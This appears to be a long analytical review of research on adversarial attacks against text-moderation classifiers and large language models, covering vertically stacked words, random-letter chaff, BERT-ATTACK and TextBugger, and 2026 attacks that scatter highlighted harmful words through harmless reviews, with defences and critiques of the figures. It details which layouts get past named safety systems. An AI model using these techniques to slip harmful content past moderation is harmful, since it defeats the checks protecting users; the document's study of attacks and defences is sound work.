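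Rusert also tested the attack on offensive posts from OLID, a dataset of abusive language, against three classifiers trained on it. The share of posts caught by BERT fell from 76.7% to 1.3%, by ALBERT from 78.3% to zero, and by XLNet, a model of the same generation, from 78.3% to 0.8%. In transfer tests, the classifiers caught between 12.9% and 27.5%. (The paper gives the number of posts as 260, but the percentages fit 240.) These results are the most relevant to moderation, but they include no harmless posts, so there is no false positive rate. *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that much larger language models also misread vertical words.

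### Compared with BERT-ATTACK and TextBugger

Rusert ran two older attacks, TextBugger and BERT-ATTACK, on the same 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews. TextBugger makes small edits to important words, while BERT-ATTACK replaces them with different words.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used one copy of BERT to fool classifiers built on another. Their program masks each word in turn to measure how much the classifier depends on it, then uses BERT to predict replacements for the important words. It leaves the original words visible during prediction, because BERT might otherwise suggest "dog" for "cat". For sentiment tasks, it also removes antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms. In one of the paper's examples, changing "story" to "plot" changed the classifier's label for a hostile review from negative to positive.

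The method cut BERT's accuracy on longer IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 11.4% by replacing 4.4% of the words. Human judges still labelled 85% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 91% of the originals. The altered reviews were much less effective against other classifiers, which labelled 71% to 87% of them correctly.

Rusert's results show the same weakness. These are the average accuracies of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa after each attack:

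| Attack | Built on the same classifier | Built on a different classifier | Average of all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VertAttack | 15.7% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 9.5% | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| TextBugger | 33.5% | 78.1% | 63.2% |

VertAttack has the best overall average only because six of the nine combinations involve transfer from one classifier to another. An attacker who could see the target's scores would do better with BERT-ATTACK against ALBERT and RoBERTa, though not against BERT. The difference in transfer makes sense because a substitute such as "plot" exploits one classifier's error, which another may not share, while writing a word vertically hides it from any classifier that receives text in rows.

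The nine results printed for TextBugger average 59.6%, not the stated 63.2%, and two of them are identical to results in BERT-ATTACK's row. Both stated averages that include those two results are higher than the printed results support. The same two wrong entries would explain both differences, so Rusert probably calculated the averages correctly and then copied two numbers into the wrong place. The ranking is the same with either average.

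The comparison also does not account for how noticeable the changes are. A reader may not notice BERT-ATTACK's changes to a review, but a column of letters is obviously deliberate. Rusert requires only that people can still understand the text, even if they notice the change.

### What people could read

To test this, Rusert took 100 of the altered Rotten Tomatoes reviews and paid three crowdworkers to label each as positive or negative. The instructions did not mention vertical reading. The majority label was correct for 77 of the altered reviews, compared with 81 of the originals.

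With 100 reviews, a difference of four could easily be due to chance, and the true loss might be zero or more than ten points. The crowdworkers still did far better than the classifiers, which scored 7% to 26% on reviews altered to fool them and about 47% on reviews altered to fool a different classifier. On unaltered reviews, the classifiers were slightly more accurate than the crowdworkers.

Rusert showed the reviews as images so that every participant would see the same layout, whether on a phone or a computer. The result therefore applies to columns that are still aligned when they reach the reader.

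### Collapsing the spaces

Because the columns depend on spaces and line breaks, an obvious defence is to remove excess whitespace before classifying the text. Rusert tried several forms of this defence on Rotten Tomatoes. In the table, a "prepared" attacker is one who built the attack against a classifier that already used the defence. Each accuracy is for the classifier the attack was built against.

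| Defence | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 14.7% | 25.8% |
| Collapse spaces | 6.7% | 29.7% | 59.8% |
| Collapse spaces, attacker prepared | 6.7% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Divide the text into words again | 37.8% | 49.2% | 62.8% |
| Divide into words again, attacker prepared | 10.0% | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| Reverse the layout | 84.4% | 84.3% | 87.3% |

Collapsing spaces more than doubled RoBERTa's accuracy but did not change BERT's. Rusert does not explain the difference, but it may come from the tokenisers. BERT's tokeniser already treats any run of whitespace as a single break between words, so collapsing the spaces beforehand cannot change the model's input. BERT's results were identical with and without the defence for all three versions of the attack, including those built on ALBERT and RoBERTa.

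RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps repeated spaces, so the unprotected model received the padding as well as the scattered letters. The padding for "hate" alone contains 27 spaces and several line breaks, a pattern seldom found in film reviews. If the padding by itself made RoBERTa misclassify reviews, the program would often have stopped after stacking only one or two words. Collapsing the spaces would then have left most of the important words intact.

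This is an inference, but other results support it. Attacks built on BERT had to succeed through the letters alone, so collapsing the spaces should help RoBERTa much less against them. RoBERTa's accuracy on those texts rose only from 46.3% to 50.0%. The same imbalance appears on AG News, where attacks built on BERT cut RoBERTa's accuracy to 25.9%, while attacks built on RoBERTa left BERT's at 86.9%. We would expect this if RoBERTa had been reacting to padding that BERT never received. The explanation does not cover ALBERT, which uses a third tokeniser and gained about 15 points from collapsing the spaces.

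The gains disappeared when the attacker was prepared for the defence. RoBERTa then fell to 9.4%, lower than with no defence, and the paper does not explain why. The defence seems to work only until an attacker finds out about it. A prepared attacker can use the same method and write a few more words vertically.

### Finding the words again

Another defence is to delete the gaps and then infer where each word begins and ends. Rusert used a program called WordSegment for this. According to *Python Word Segmentation*, it relies on counts of the 333,000 most common words in a very large collection of web text and counts of 250,000 two-word phrases. It can join stray letters, but not always into the right word. In the restaurant complaint, it might turn "a t e" into "ate", because the "h" is still in the line above.

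Segmentation raised accuracy to between 37.8% and 62.8% against an unprepared attacker but barely helped against a prepared one. By default, the program also converts ordinary text to lower case and removes its punctuation, according to *Using a Different Corpus*. Rusert gives no accuracy for unaltered reviews after segmentation, so any loss of accuracy from using it routinely is unknown.

Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text into characters, matters for a different reason. An attacker can post the text as an image to preserve the layout, and the platform then has to extract the words before it can classify them. Rusert drew the altered reviews as images, read them back with a free OCR program called Tesseract, and ran the classifiers on the output. BERT's accuracy rose from 6.7% to 40.5%, ALBERT's from 13.6% to 35.7% and RoBERTa's from 9.4% to 37.7%. (The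 paper says that the classifiers in this test used the word segmenter, but the starting figures match the results for collapsed spaces.)

All three were still worse than a program that always gave the more common label, which would score 53.3%. The scores could have improved even if OCR recovered no vertical words, because Tesseract's output probably differed slightly from the text the attacker had used to tune the attack, so the attack had to transfer to different text. Rusert points out that an attacker could include OCR in the trial runs too.

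### Reversing the layout

The only defence that nearly restored the original accuracy was a program that reverses the attack. It splits the text at line breaks and checks each row for a string longer than one character. If it finds one, it treats the row as a normal line of text. If the row has only single characters, it attaches each to the text above it in the last normal line. In the complaint, the three rows below "h" complete "hate". "Deserves n love." contains longer words, so it starts a new line, and the "o" below it completes "no".

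Across all nine combinations of attack and classifier, accuracy returned to between 82.6% and 88.4%, compared with 84.8% to 88.6% for the originals. Some of the remaining errors came from reviews in which every word was vertical. These reviews have no row containing a longer word, so the program cannot detect where a new line begins.

The test strongly favours the defence, because the defender knew exactly how the attacker's program arranged its letters. Someone writing columns by hand might align them less carefully or start a word above the line. Rusert also tested the defence only on altered reviews, but ordinary text can have rows of single characters too, such as a list of answers to a multiple-choice test. The defence would attach those characters to the line above.

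### Random letters in the padding

Rusert then changed the attack to defeat the reversal. Instead of leaving all the padding blank, the program replaces each space in it with a random letter at a set probability, except next to a vertical word or below an original gap. He calls these letters "chaff". At a rate of 30%, the start of the complaint might look like this:

```
I really h this restaurant, it
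   ku    a  p    r  dm       o
f    s   t   g  l  y   cv
  b   n  e  w     ih     x  j
```

The reversal program can wrongly attach single random letters to words such as "really" and "this", which were not vertical. It can also fail when two random letters are side by side, like "ku", because it treats the row as a normal line of text and never puts "hate" back together. A row below this line has 24 padding spaces in 19 adjacent pairs. If each space is filled independently, a row will have on average about 0.05 pairs in which both spaces become letters at a rate of 5%, and 1.7 at 30%. At low rates the program should therefore mostly add letters to the wrong words, and at high rates it should misread most of the rows.

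Accuracy after reversal fell steadily as the rate rose. The last column is again an average calculated from the published results.

| Padding filled | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa | After transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| 5% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 67.4% | 72.0% |
| 20% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 50.2% | 65.2% |
| 30% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 40.5% | 61.6% |
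| 60% | 27.7% | 28.9% | 35.9% | 59.9% |

The random letters made little difference unless a defender tried to rebuild the columns. Without that step, at 30%, BERT scored 5.8% with them instead of 6.7%, and RoBERTa 23.7% instead of 25.8%.

#### Were the texts still readable?

The attack has to fool the classifier while keeping the text readable to people. Rusert repeated the crowdworker study with 30% of the padding filled and concluded that the texts remained readable because, for 83% of them, at least one of the three readers answered correctly. This is a weak standard for a question with two possible answers, since at least one of three people guessing at random would be right 87.5% of the time.

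The table compares the results with coin tosses. The final column, calculated from the other three columns, gives the share of all individual answers that were correct.

| Version of the reviews | At least one reader right | Majority right | All three right | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 81% | 49% | 75% |
| Vertical words | 92% | 77% | 47% | 72% |
| Vertical words, 30% of padding filled | 83% | 47% | 23% | 51% |
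| Coin tosses | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |

With the random letters, individual readers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. All three gave the same answer on 40% of the reviews, compared with the 25% expected by chance, but that shared answer was wrong almost as often as it was right. Perhaps they judged by the words that were still horizontal, which the program had ranked as least important.

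At this rate the attack hid the opinion from people as well as from the classifier. The classifiers may even have done better than people. On reviews altered to fool a different classifier, they averaged 61.6% accuracy after reversal, while the majority of human readers was right on 47%.

Filling less of the padding with random letters might suit an attacker better. With 10% filled, BERT's accuracy after reversal was 64.8%, about 20 points below its level without random letters, and readers would have a third as many stray letters to ignore as at 30%. Rusert tested people only at 30%, so nobody has shown that random letters can defeat the reversal while leaving the text readable.

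### Keeping the columns in place

Rusert acknowledges that many websites do not preserve the spacing the columns depend on. A site may delete extra line breaks when someone submits a post, and browsers usually collapse the padding. The complaint would then run together on one line, as it does for BERT, and the reader would have to work out the words from the same string of characters as the classifier. The letters also line up only if every character has the same width, and most websites use fonts in which an "i" is narrower than an "m".

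Collapsing spaces may therefore protect a website better than the accuracy figures suggest, if the site collapses them in the published post as well as in the classifier's copy. BERT would still misclassify the post, but other users would no longer see the vertical word. An attacker could respond by putting each letter on its own line with nothing beside it, which needs no padding and works on any site that keeps single line breaks.

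## Vertical words and large language models

In *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations*, Li and colleagues tested twelve large language models and found that they mostly could not cope with words whose letters were stacked vertically. When GPT-4o had to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, its accuracy fell from 91% to 60%, and guessing would have scored 50%. These failures are more surprising than those of Rusert's classifiers, because the training data of large language models includes acrostics, word puzzles and plenty of badly laid-out text. Rusert's classifiers were each trained on a single task, probably with few columns of letters in the data.

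### Letting a model pick the words

Rusert's search for the important words takes dozens of runs per text, which would be slow and expensive with a large model. Li and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o-mini to pick out the key words, two per sentence in CoLA and four per text in the other datasets. They wrote these words vertically in a grid as tall as the longest word and left the rest of the text horizontal. They built each attack without querying the target model and made only one attempt per text.

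The targets were four OpenAI models and eight open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen families. Each labelled 100 texts from each of five datasets, four of which Rusert had also used. The fifth, Jigsaw Toxicity, contains online comments. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Average of twelve models | Range with vertical words |
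|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95% → 68% | 94% → 63% | 51% to 68% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 90% → 65% | 90% → 57% | 42% to 65% |
| QNLI | 90% → 70% | 85% → 65% | 59% to 71% |
| CoLA | 87% → 47% | 84% → 49% | 47% to 52% |
| Jigsaw Toxicity | 91% → 60% | 87% → 59% | 53% to 64% |

With only 100 texts, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models under attack is unreliable. Most of the drops in score, however, are far too large to be due to chance. Newer and larger models had no clear advantage, and GPT-3.5 scored 62% on the comments, slightly above GPT-4o.

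CoLA is a doubtful test for the same reason as in Rusert's study. All twelve models scored close to the 50% they would get by calling every altered sentence ungrammatical.

The twelve models did about ten points better on film reviews, but no better on QNLI, than the small classifiers in Rusert's transfer tests, where the attacker also had not queried the target. The comparison is rough because Rusert's program did not write a fixed number of words vertically.

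### Which way the errors went

For two datasets, Li and colleagues also published counts of right and wrong answers under each label:

| Correct answers | Original | Vertical words |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments labelled toxic | 43 of 50 (86%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| Harmless comments labelled harmless | 46 of 50 (92%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Negative reviews labelled negative | 49 of 54 (91%) | 13 of 54 (24%) |
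| Positive reviews labelled positive | 43 of 46 (93%) | 39 of 46 (85%) |

The paper does not name the model behind these counts, and the totals match none of the twelve models in the main results, so they may come from a separate run. They are still the most useful figures for moderation. The filter let 72% of the toxic comments through, even though its overall accuracy was 62%. It also flagged slightly fewer harmless comments than before, so an operator who monitored only false positives would not notice the problem.

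### Would deleting the words do as much harm?

GPT-4o-mini chose the words that mattered most, and a text would be harder to classify without them in any layout. Take the complaint "The soup was cold and the waiter rude", with "cold" and "rude" stacked:

```
The soup was c and the waiter r
             o                u
             l                d
             d                e
```

A model that could not read the columns would be left with "The soup was" and "and the waiter", which could come from a complaint or from praise. A fair test would give each model the original text, the vertical version, and a version with the vertical words deleted. Scoring higher on the vertical version than on the deleted one would mean that the model had read some of the columns, while scoring lower would mean that the loose letters had misled it.

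Li and colleagues did not test deleting the words instead of making them vertical, but their results fit the idea that the models lost those words. In an experiment with nine models, accuracy fell as more words became vertical, then levelled off. Li and colleagues explain that by then most of the informative words were vertical and the rest had little influence. Deleting words should produce much the same curve. The errors on toxic comments also fit, since a comment without its insult normally looks harmless. For example, the paper's "You are a talented idiot who never fails to surprise me" becomes a clumsy compliment without "idiot". These results don't rule out an extra effect from the stray letters.

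The difference hardly matters to a moderator, because deleting an insult also hides it from its target, while writing it vertically does not. Three graduate students, all native English speakers, labelled texts from four of the datasets in both original and vertical form. Their average accuracy was between 92% and 97% on the originals and changed by at most a third of a percentage point on the vertical versions. However, they saw every text twice, and shuffling the order would not stop them from recognising a comment. Rusert's crowdworkers, who did not see both versions of a text, also did nearly as well on the altered reviews as on the originals.

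### Fifteen tokens for one word

Li and colleagues propose two connected causes, both based on Llama-3.1-8B. Its tokeniser encodes "vertical" as one token when written horizontally and as fifteen when written as a column, which is consistent with eight letters and the seven line breaks between them. The model has learned much less about that sequence than about the single token.

The other proposed cause is a loss of attention between the word and the label. In a sentence about a character who "appears miserable", the researchers measured how strongly each token was linked to the label "negative". The link from "miserable" was strong when the word was horizontal, but no letter of the vertical version had a link that strong. They found the same with "idiot" and the label "toxic".

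The measurements cover only two sentences and one small model, and they cannot show that weak attention caused the wrong answers. If the model never recognised the word, it had nothing to connect to the label, and the weak attention would be a result of that failure.

Later experiments suggest that splitting a word into letters is only a small part of the problem for larger models. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, 2025) gave several models school maths problems with one character per token, in the normal order. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. It fell further for Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the attention analysis, from 82.8% to 69.6%. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) report that models trained to follow instructions kept up to 90.8% of their performance with single-character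 tokens, across 20 benchmarks.

A column splits the word and puts other material between its letters. In the soup example, padding and the letters of "rude" separate the letters of "cold".

Zhuo and colleagues tested a different kind of separation by inserting invisible control characters after every character of a problem, including the spaces. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one inserted character each time and to 2.2% with three, even though the model could reason at length before answering. The inserted characters were chosen at random from a set of 256, which makes them harder to filter out than regular padding, and the letters stayed in order. Still, the loss is much larger than from splitting alone, so the scattering of the letters is more likely to be the main cause than the number of tokens. A direct test would stack a single word with nothing beside it, then add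 the padding and the other columns one at a time.

### Three ways of prompting

Li and colleagues first added "think step by step" to the prompt. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on average across the sixty combinations of model and dataset. The two Llama 3 models had the biggest gains, rising 11 and 9 points on Rotten Tomatoes to reach 53% and 55%. In an example from the paper, GPT-4 reasoned about the text without joining the letters into words, and then guessed.

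Telling the model what to look for helped a little. The researchers told it that some words were vertical and asked it to identify them, rebuild the sentence and then classify it. GPT-3.5 gained 2 points on SST-2 and GPT-4 gained 8 on Rotten Tomatoes.

Accuracy rose much more when the prompt included three worked examples, each an altered text with a detailed analysis that rebuilt the original sentence. GPT-3.5's gain on SST-2 grew to 15 points. GPT-4's gain on Rotten Tomatoes grew to 26 points, which brought its accuracy to about 90%, compared with 93% on unaltered reviews. GPT-4o also came close to its normal accuracy. Smaller models improved less, with Gemma2-9B gaining about 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B about 15. In one answer, GPT-4 listed the letters of "overburdened", "complicated" and "banal" before labelling the review negative, so it could evidently read vertical words, though it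 had not attempted to without the examples.

The experiment with invisible characters shows a similar pattern, and a possible reason is that step-by-step reasoning does not help much unless one of the steps is to restore the text. With its longer reasoning mode off and one character inserted each time, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems with no advice, 66.0% with an instruction to remove the noise, and 78.8% after one worked example. Zhuo and colleagues also checked how often the answers contained a cleaned-up version of the problem. Llama-3.1-70B wrote one in 5% of cases without advice, 26.8% with the instruction, and 100% with an example.

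#### Knowing about the columns in advance

The examples work because somebody has already seen the attack and written out how to undo it. The operators of a moderation service would not know in advance which comments contain vertical words, so they would have to send the three examples with every comment or first run a program that looks for rows of single letters. The program's author would also have to anticipate words written in columns, and a program that found them could rebuild the words itself, as Rusert's reversal did.

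The defence may also be narrow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that each task needs its own examples. They did not test whether examples of words written downwards help with words written upwards or diagonally, which an attacker could use instead with no extra effort. They also did not report how the examples affect results on ordinary comments. A model given three demonstrations of hidden words might start detecting them in shopping lists and poems, which would raise the false positive rate.

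Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on vertical text as an alternative, but did not try it because they lacked the data and computing power. Fine-tuning would remove the need for the long prompt, but someone would still have to produce examples of the right layouts.

### Tests on newer models

All twelve models had been released by mid-2024, a year before Li and colleagues presented the work at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the reasoning or frontier models of 2025 and 2026. In *À la recherche du sens perdu*, Erziev (2025) mentions anecdotal evidence that some models could understand text in a similar top-to-bottom format, but does not study it systematically.

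Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, set a related task in plain text. They hid one word in a square grid of letters, in any of eight directions, told the model the word and asked for the coordinates of its letters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the test twice, once answering directly and once with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. These are the average scores on the five smallest grids that could hold the word, with credit for partly correct answers:

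| Model | 3 letters | 6 letters | 9 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.5% | 20% | 47.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | 95% | 30% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 95% | 35% | 72.2% |

On the five largest grids, up to 100 letters wide, no model scored above 2%. The models did best on words written left to right and worst on words written bottom to top. The extra reasoning made no consistent difference. Claude nearly always reported finding the word, whether or not its coordinates were right.

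Moderation is harder than this task in one way and easier in another. A moderator has to notice an insult that nobody has pointed out, but does not have to count rows and columns, which is where Bai and colleagues found many errors in their other tasks. The low scores on large grids are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a four-word attack on a short comment. The gap between GPT-4o and the later models on small grids is more relevant, and suggests that later models might do better on Li and colleagues' test.

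Reasoning did help in the experiment with invisible characters. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 94.4% of the maths problems without any inserted characters, 88.5% with one inserted each time and 70.6% with three. A model like that might well read a few vertical words correctly without being told to, though many operators would find it too slow and expensive to run on every comment.

An operator could also turn the text into a picture, which preserves the columns, and give it to a model that accepts images. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Vertically Written Japanese Text* (2025) tested models on images of Japanese, which people often write in columns. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 partly followed the reading order but misread more characters than in horizontal text. Training one open model on such images improved its score substantially. English columns scattered through horizontal sentences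 may be harder, since people don't normally write that way.

The nearest comparison for the most recent models uses Chinese text. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on moderation tasks. It altered characters by splitting them into their visible parts, so that 加 ("add") became 力口, or by replacing the parts with look-alikes from other scripts. Two annotators recovered the original character from 99% of the altered forms.

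The share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of acceptable texts they flagged rose by 4.7. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, even though the models kept just 75.7% of the verdicts they had got right on the originals, so some of their earlier mistakes must have turned into correct answers. Altering the words that determined the label did more damage than altering the words around them.

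The six-point effect is much smaller than the 58-point fall in Li and colleagues' toxic comments. The difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to better models, because the parts of a split Chinese character stay side by side and in order, whereas a column scatters the letters of a word over several lines. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) did include vertical layouts when they tested thirteen moderation systems in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*.

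## Scattered and stacked words against moderation systems in 2026

VertAttack and the later tests on large language models put each letter of a hidden word on its own row. Yang and colleagues usually kept harmful words whole and scattered them through a longer harmless text, such as a hotel review, using highlighting or another visual cue to catch the reader's eye. They report that people recognised the hidden message more than 86% of the time, while moderation systems caught fewer than 1% of the texts when the attacker had three tries at each. They presented the work at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, in August 2026.

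Attacks such as TextBugger try to keep their edits inconspicuous. Here the attacker wants the reader to notice. In this harmless example, the message runs down the left side in capitals:

```
FEED The room was quiet and clean, and
THE staff at the desk were friendly.
CAT Breakfast started at seven, with
TONIGHT plenty of fruit and coffee.
```

A reader soon sees the four capitalised words as a sentence, but a classifier receives them as part of one long review, with seven other words between "FEED" and "THE".

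The researchers varied three features of the hidden message:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the pieces | Whole words; fragments of at least two letters; a mixture of fragments and single letters |
| Placement | Down the left side, the middle or the right side; along either diagonal; at random |
| Styling | Bold; colour; highlighting; circled letters; capitals; underscores in place of letters |

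Combining them gives 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 layouts. The attack starts with a user study to find the layouts that people recognise most easily. A program that needs only the moderation system's verdict then tries the best ones in order until one gets through.

### Which layouts people noticed

In the first round of the study, 120 people recruited online compared pairs of passages that hid the same harmful content in different ways, and chose the passage that made the content easier to recognise. A layout's score is the share of its comparisons in which the participant chose it or rated the two equally easy. The averages below are calculated from the published smartphone scores.

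| Feature | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Styling | Underscores, 0.22 | Bold and highlighting, both 0.70 |
| Size of the pieces | Mixture, 0.49 | Whole words, 0.65 |
| Placement | Middle, 0.50 | Left side, 0.62 |

Styling made the most difference, even without the underscores, since capitals averaged only 0.44. The scores for single layouts are much less reliable than these averages. Many seem to be based on about a dozen appearances each (0.909 is ten elevenths), so chance probably affected which 21 layouts reached the second round.

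That round measured recognition more directly. Another 250 people read reviews on their phones, said whether each contained anything harmful, and typed the words they found. The researchers checked the typed answers by hand and rejected those that only repeated the harmless text. Average recognition was 83% by the participants' own account and 80% after the check. The best layout, whole words scattered at random with highlighting, reached 92%.

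Ten layouts reached the required 80%. Four used highlighting, three used circled letters, two used bold and one used colour. Nine of the ten kept every word whole, so the final attack made little use of the word splitting that had worked against older classifiers.

#### Readers who knew what to look for

All participants had read a warning about harmful language, and the survey asked them to look for such language. To test whether the warning alone made people report harm, Yang and colleagues ran two further surveys that contained only harmless texts. Participants wrongly reported harm in 2.7% of judgements in one survey and 3.4% in the other, so the high recognition rates were not simply due to a habit of answering yes.

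These checks do not measure how many people would notice the message while scrolling through reviews. The researchers acknowledge that their rates apply to informed and attentive readers. Practice may also have helped these readers, because someone who has found one highlighted sentence will probably look for highlighting in the next text.

An experiment with pictures suggests that people recognize hidden words less often without a warning. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hid words in images, for example by arranging seashells into letters, and paired each image with a sentence that became harmful once the reader found the word. Four people who had been told to look for words found 96% to 98% of them. Another 114 people, who were not told about hidden words, judged whether posts were harmful and were right in 64% to 89% of cases, depending on image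 type and device. The two groups had different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but recognition of scattered words could well be lower than 86% without a warning.

### Results by moderation system

The thirteen systems came from six companies:

- **Google:** Perspective, two sizes of ShieldGemma, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite
- **OpenAI:** its moderation service, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o
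- **Amazon:** Comprehend and Nova Lite 2.0
- **Meta:** Llama Guard 3
- **Microsoft:** Azure AI Content Safety
- **Enkrypt AI:** Guardrails

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard are language models trained for moderation, while the Gemini, GPT and Nova models are general-purpose.

The researchers took short harmful texts in five categories (hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults) and combined them with harmless reviews. The table shows how much of the harmful text ten of the systems caught when the attacker had one attempt and used the highlighted, randomly scattered layout. Each range runs from a system's worst category to its best.

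| System | Caught unaltered | Caught after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 45–75% | 0% |
| Enkrypt AI Guardrails | 65–97% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75–98% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75–100% | 0–1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78–97% | 0–5% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |

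Azure did best after the attack even though it had caught fewer of the original texts than most of the others, so a stricter overall setting probably doesn't explain its result. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash both before and after the attack, but one pair of models is weak evidence that newer models resist the attack better. None of the general-purpose models was its company's strongest by the time of the conference.

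#### Three attempts

With three attempts, the program succeeds on a text if the system accepts any of up to three layouts. A detection rate below 1% therefore means the system flagged all three layouts for fewer than 1% of the texts. A platform that suspends accounts after one rejected post would stop some of these attacks earlier.

The 86% is the lowest recognition rate among the three layouts in the user study. The researchers did not have people read each text that got past a system. *EvoHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of evasive writing in general, counts an evasion as successful only if the text also stays readable. After up to 12 rounds of revision, the success rate, averaged over leading language models, exceeded 80% for 139 of its 229 groups of evasive expressions.

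The claim that detection was below 1% "across evaluated systems" also seems somewhat too strong. In the results section, evasion reached "up to" 100%, which is the attack's best case. Azure still caught as many as 4.2% in a test of harmful sentences of different lengths. Four smaller toxicity classifiers, built on BERT and RoBERTa and not among the thirteen, caught 12% to 16% after three attempts. The attack is still very effective on these figures, but an operator can't assume that all systems are equally vulnerable.

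#### Older attacks on the same systems

Yang and colleagues also ran TextBugger and two similar attacks. TextBugger's evasion rate ranged from 5.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 62.3% on the smaller ShieldGemma. These rates include texts the systems would have missed anyway. For all ten systems in the table above, TextBugger's rate falls within the range of the system's miss rates on unaltered texts, so its edits may have had little effect.

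Current moderation systems therefore seem to cope well with small misspellings and split words. The comparison is less useful for judging how much stronger the new attack is, because TextBugger only edits the harmful text, while the new method also surrounds it with harmless writing. That added writing can hide a message from a classifier even without an unusual layout.

### Placement, padding and highlighting

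When the researchers scattered harmful words through harmless text without any styling, 70% of the texts got past Perspective. Adding the highlighting raised this to 99%. So most of the evasion came from mixing harmful words with harmless ones, which also explains why so many different layouts worked.

It is less clear why highlighting would affect Perspective, which scores text and not its appearance. The texts may have included the formatting codes for the highlighting, which would put extra symbols around each harmful word and separate the words further. If so, a platform that removes formatting before calling the classifier would face an evasion rate closer to 70%.

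The 70% has two possible causes. Scattering breaks up the phrase, and the harmless words outweigh the harmful ones, much as "love" and lists of common words did in the 2018 experiments. In one dataset, each text had more than 20 harmless words for every harmful one. Testing the intact harmful sentence inside the same review would show how much effect the padding has by itself.

The researchers also plotted numerical representations of the texts on a map. Altered texts that kept 10% of the harmless words overlapped with the harmful texts, and those that kept 90% lay among the harmless ones. This fits their explanation that a system judges the text as a whole. But shortening the harmless text barely improved detection by the two services they tested. At each of eleven proportions, at least 94.6% of the texts got past Perspective and at least 91.9% got past Azure. Each figure comes from about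 37 texts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

The data do not separate the effects of layout and styling on human readers, because every layout in the study used one of the six styles. The study therefore did not measure how often people notice scattered words that look like the rest of the text. The low scores for capitals and underscores suggest that readers would often miss such words. Unstyled words might then get past both the classifier and the audience.

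### What a platform would preserve

A message that runs down the left side depends on where the lines break. If the writer types a line break before each word, the words stay at the left on any screen, although a narrow phone may add lines between them. Without typed breaks, a word at the start of a line on a phone can land in the middle of a line on a laptop. Diagonal layouts are even easier to disrupt. The random layout needs no alignment, and people recognised it best once the words were highlighted, so the most effective version of the attack hardly depends on whitespace.

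The attack depends on formatting, which differs between sites. Yang and colleagues list highlighting, bold, circled letters and colour as available on X and Discord, but only bold and circled letters on YouTube. Reddit shows highlighted text on a grey background instead of the yellow used in the study. When they replaced highlighting with other styles, the lowest recognition rate fell only from 86% to 84%, and the highest evasion rate was still 100%.

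Length also limits the attack. A five-word message with 20 harmless words for each harmful one has more than 100 words, or roughly 600 characters. That is about twice the limit the paper gives for a post on X and around the limit for a comment on Stack Overflow. The results with shorter harmless text suggest that an attacker could work within such limits.

### Defences that read the text

The researchers first tried changing the threshold on Perspective and Azure. Even the best settings gave little protection, and stricter ones substantially reduced accuracy on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, presumably through false positives. (One sentence in the paper says that lowering the threshold increases evasion, which must be a slip, since it makes a system stricter.)

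Normalisation would remove some of the options. NFKC turns circled letters into ordinary ones, and a program can strip bold, colour and highlighting. Capitals would remain, and the researchers estimate that capitalised words down the left side reach about 80% of readers. As with VertAttack's columns, readers would still see the message unless the platform also changed the published post, which would remove bold and highlighting for other users too.

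A more targeted program could collect the words in a post that share the same formatting, keep them in order and classify them separately from the rest. In the hotel review, this would produce "FEED THE CAT TONIGHT". The method would probably cause false positives, because words can look worse out of context. If a film review puts "shoot", "dead" and "cut" in bold, a classifier given only those words might label it violent. Nobody appears to have tested this method on the attack.

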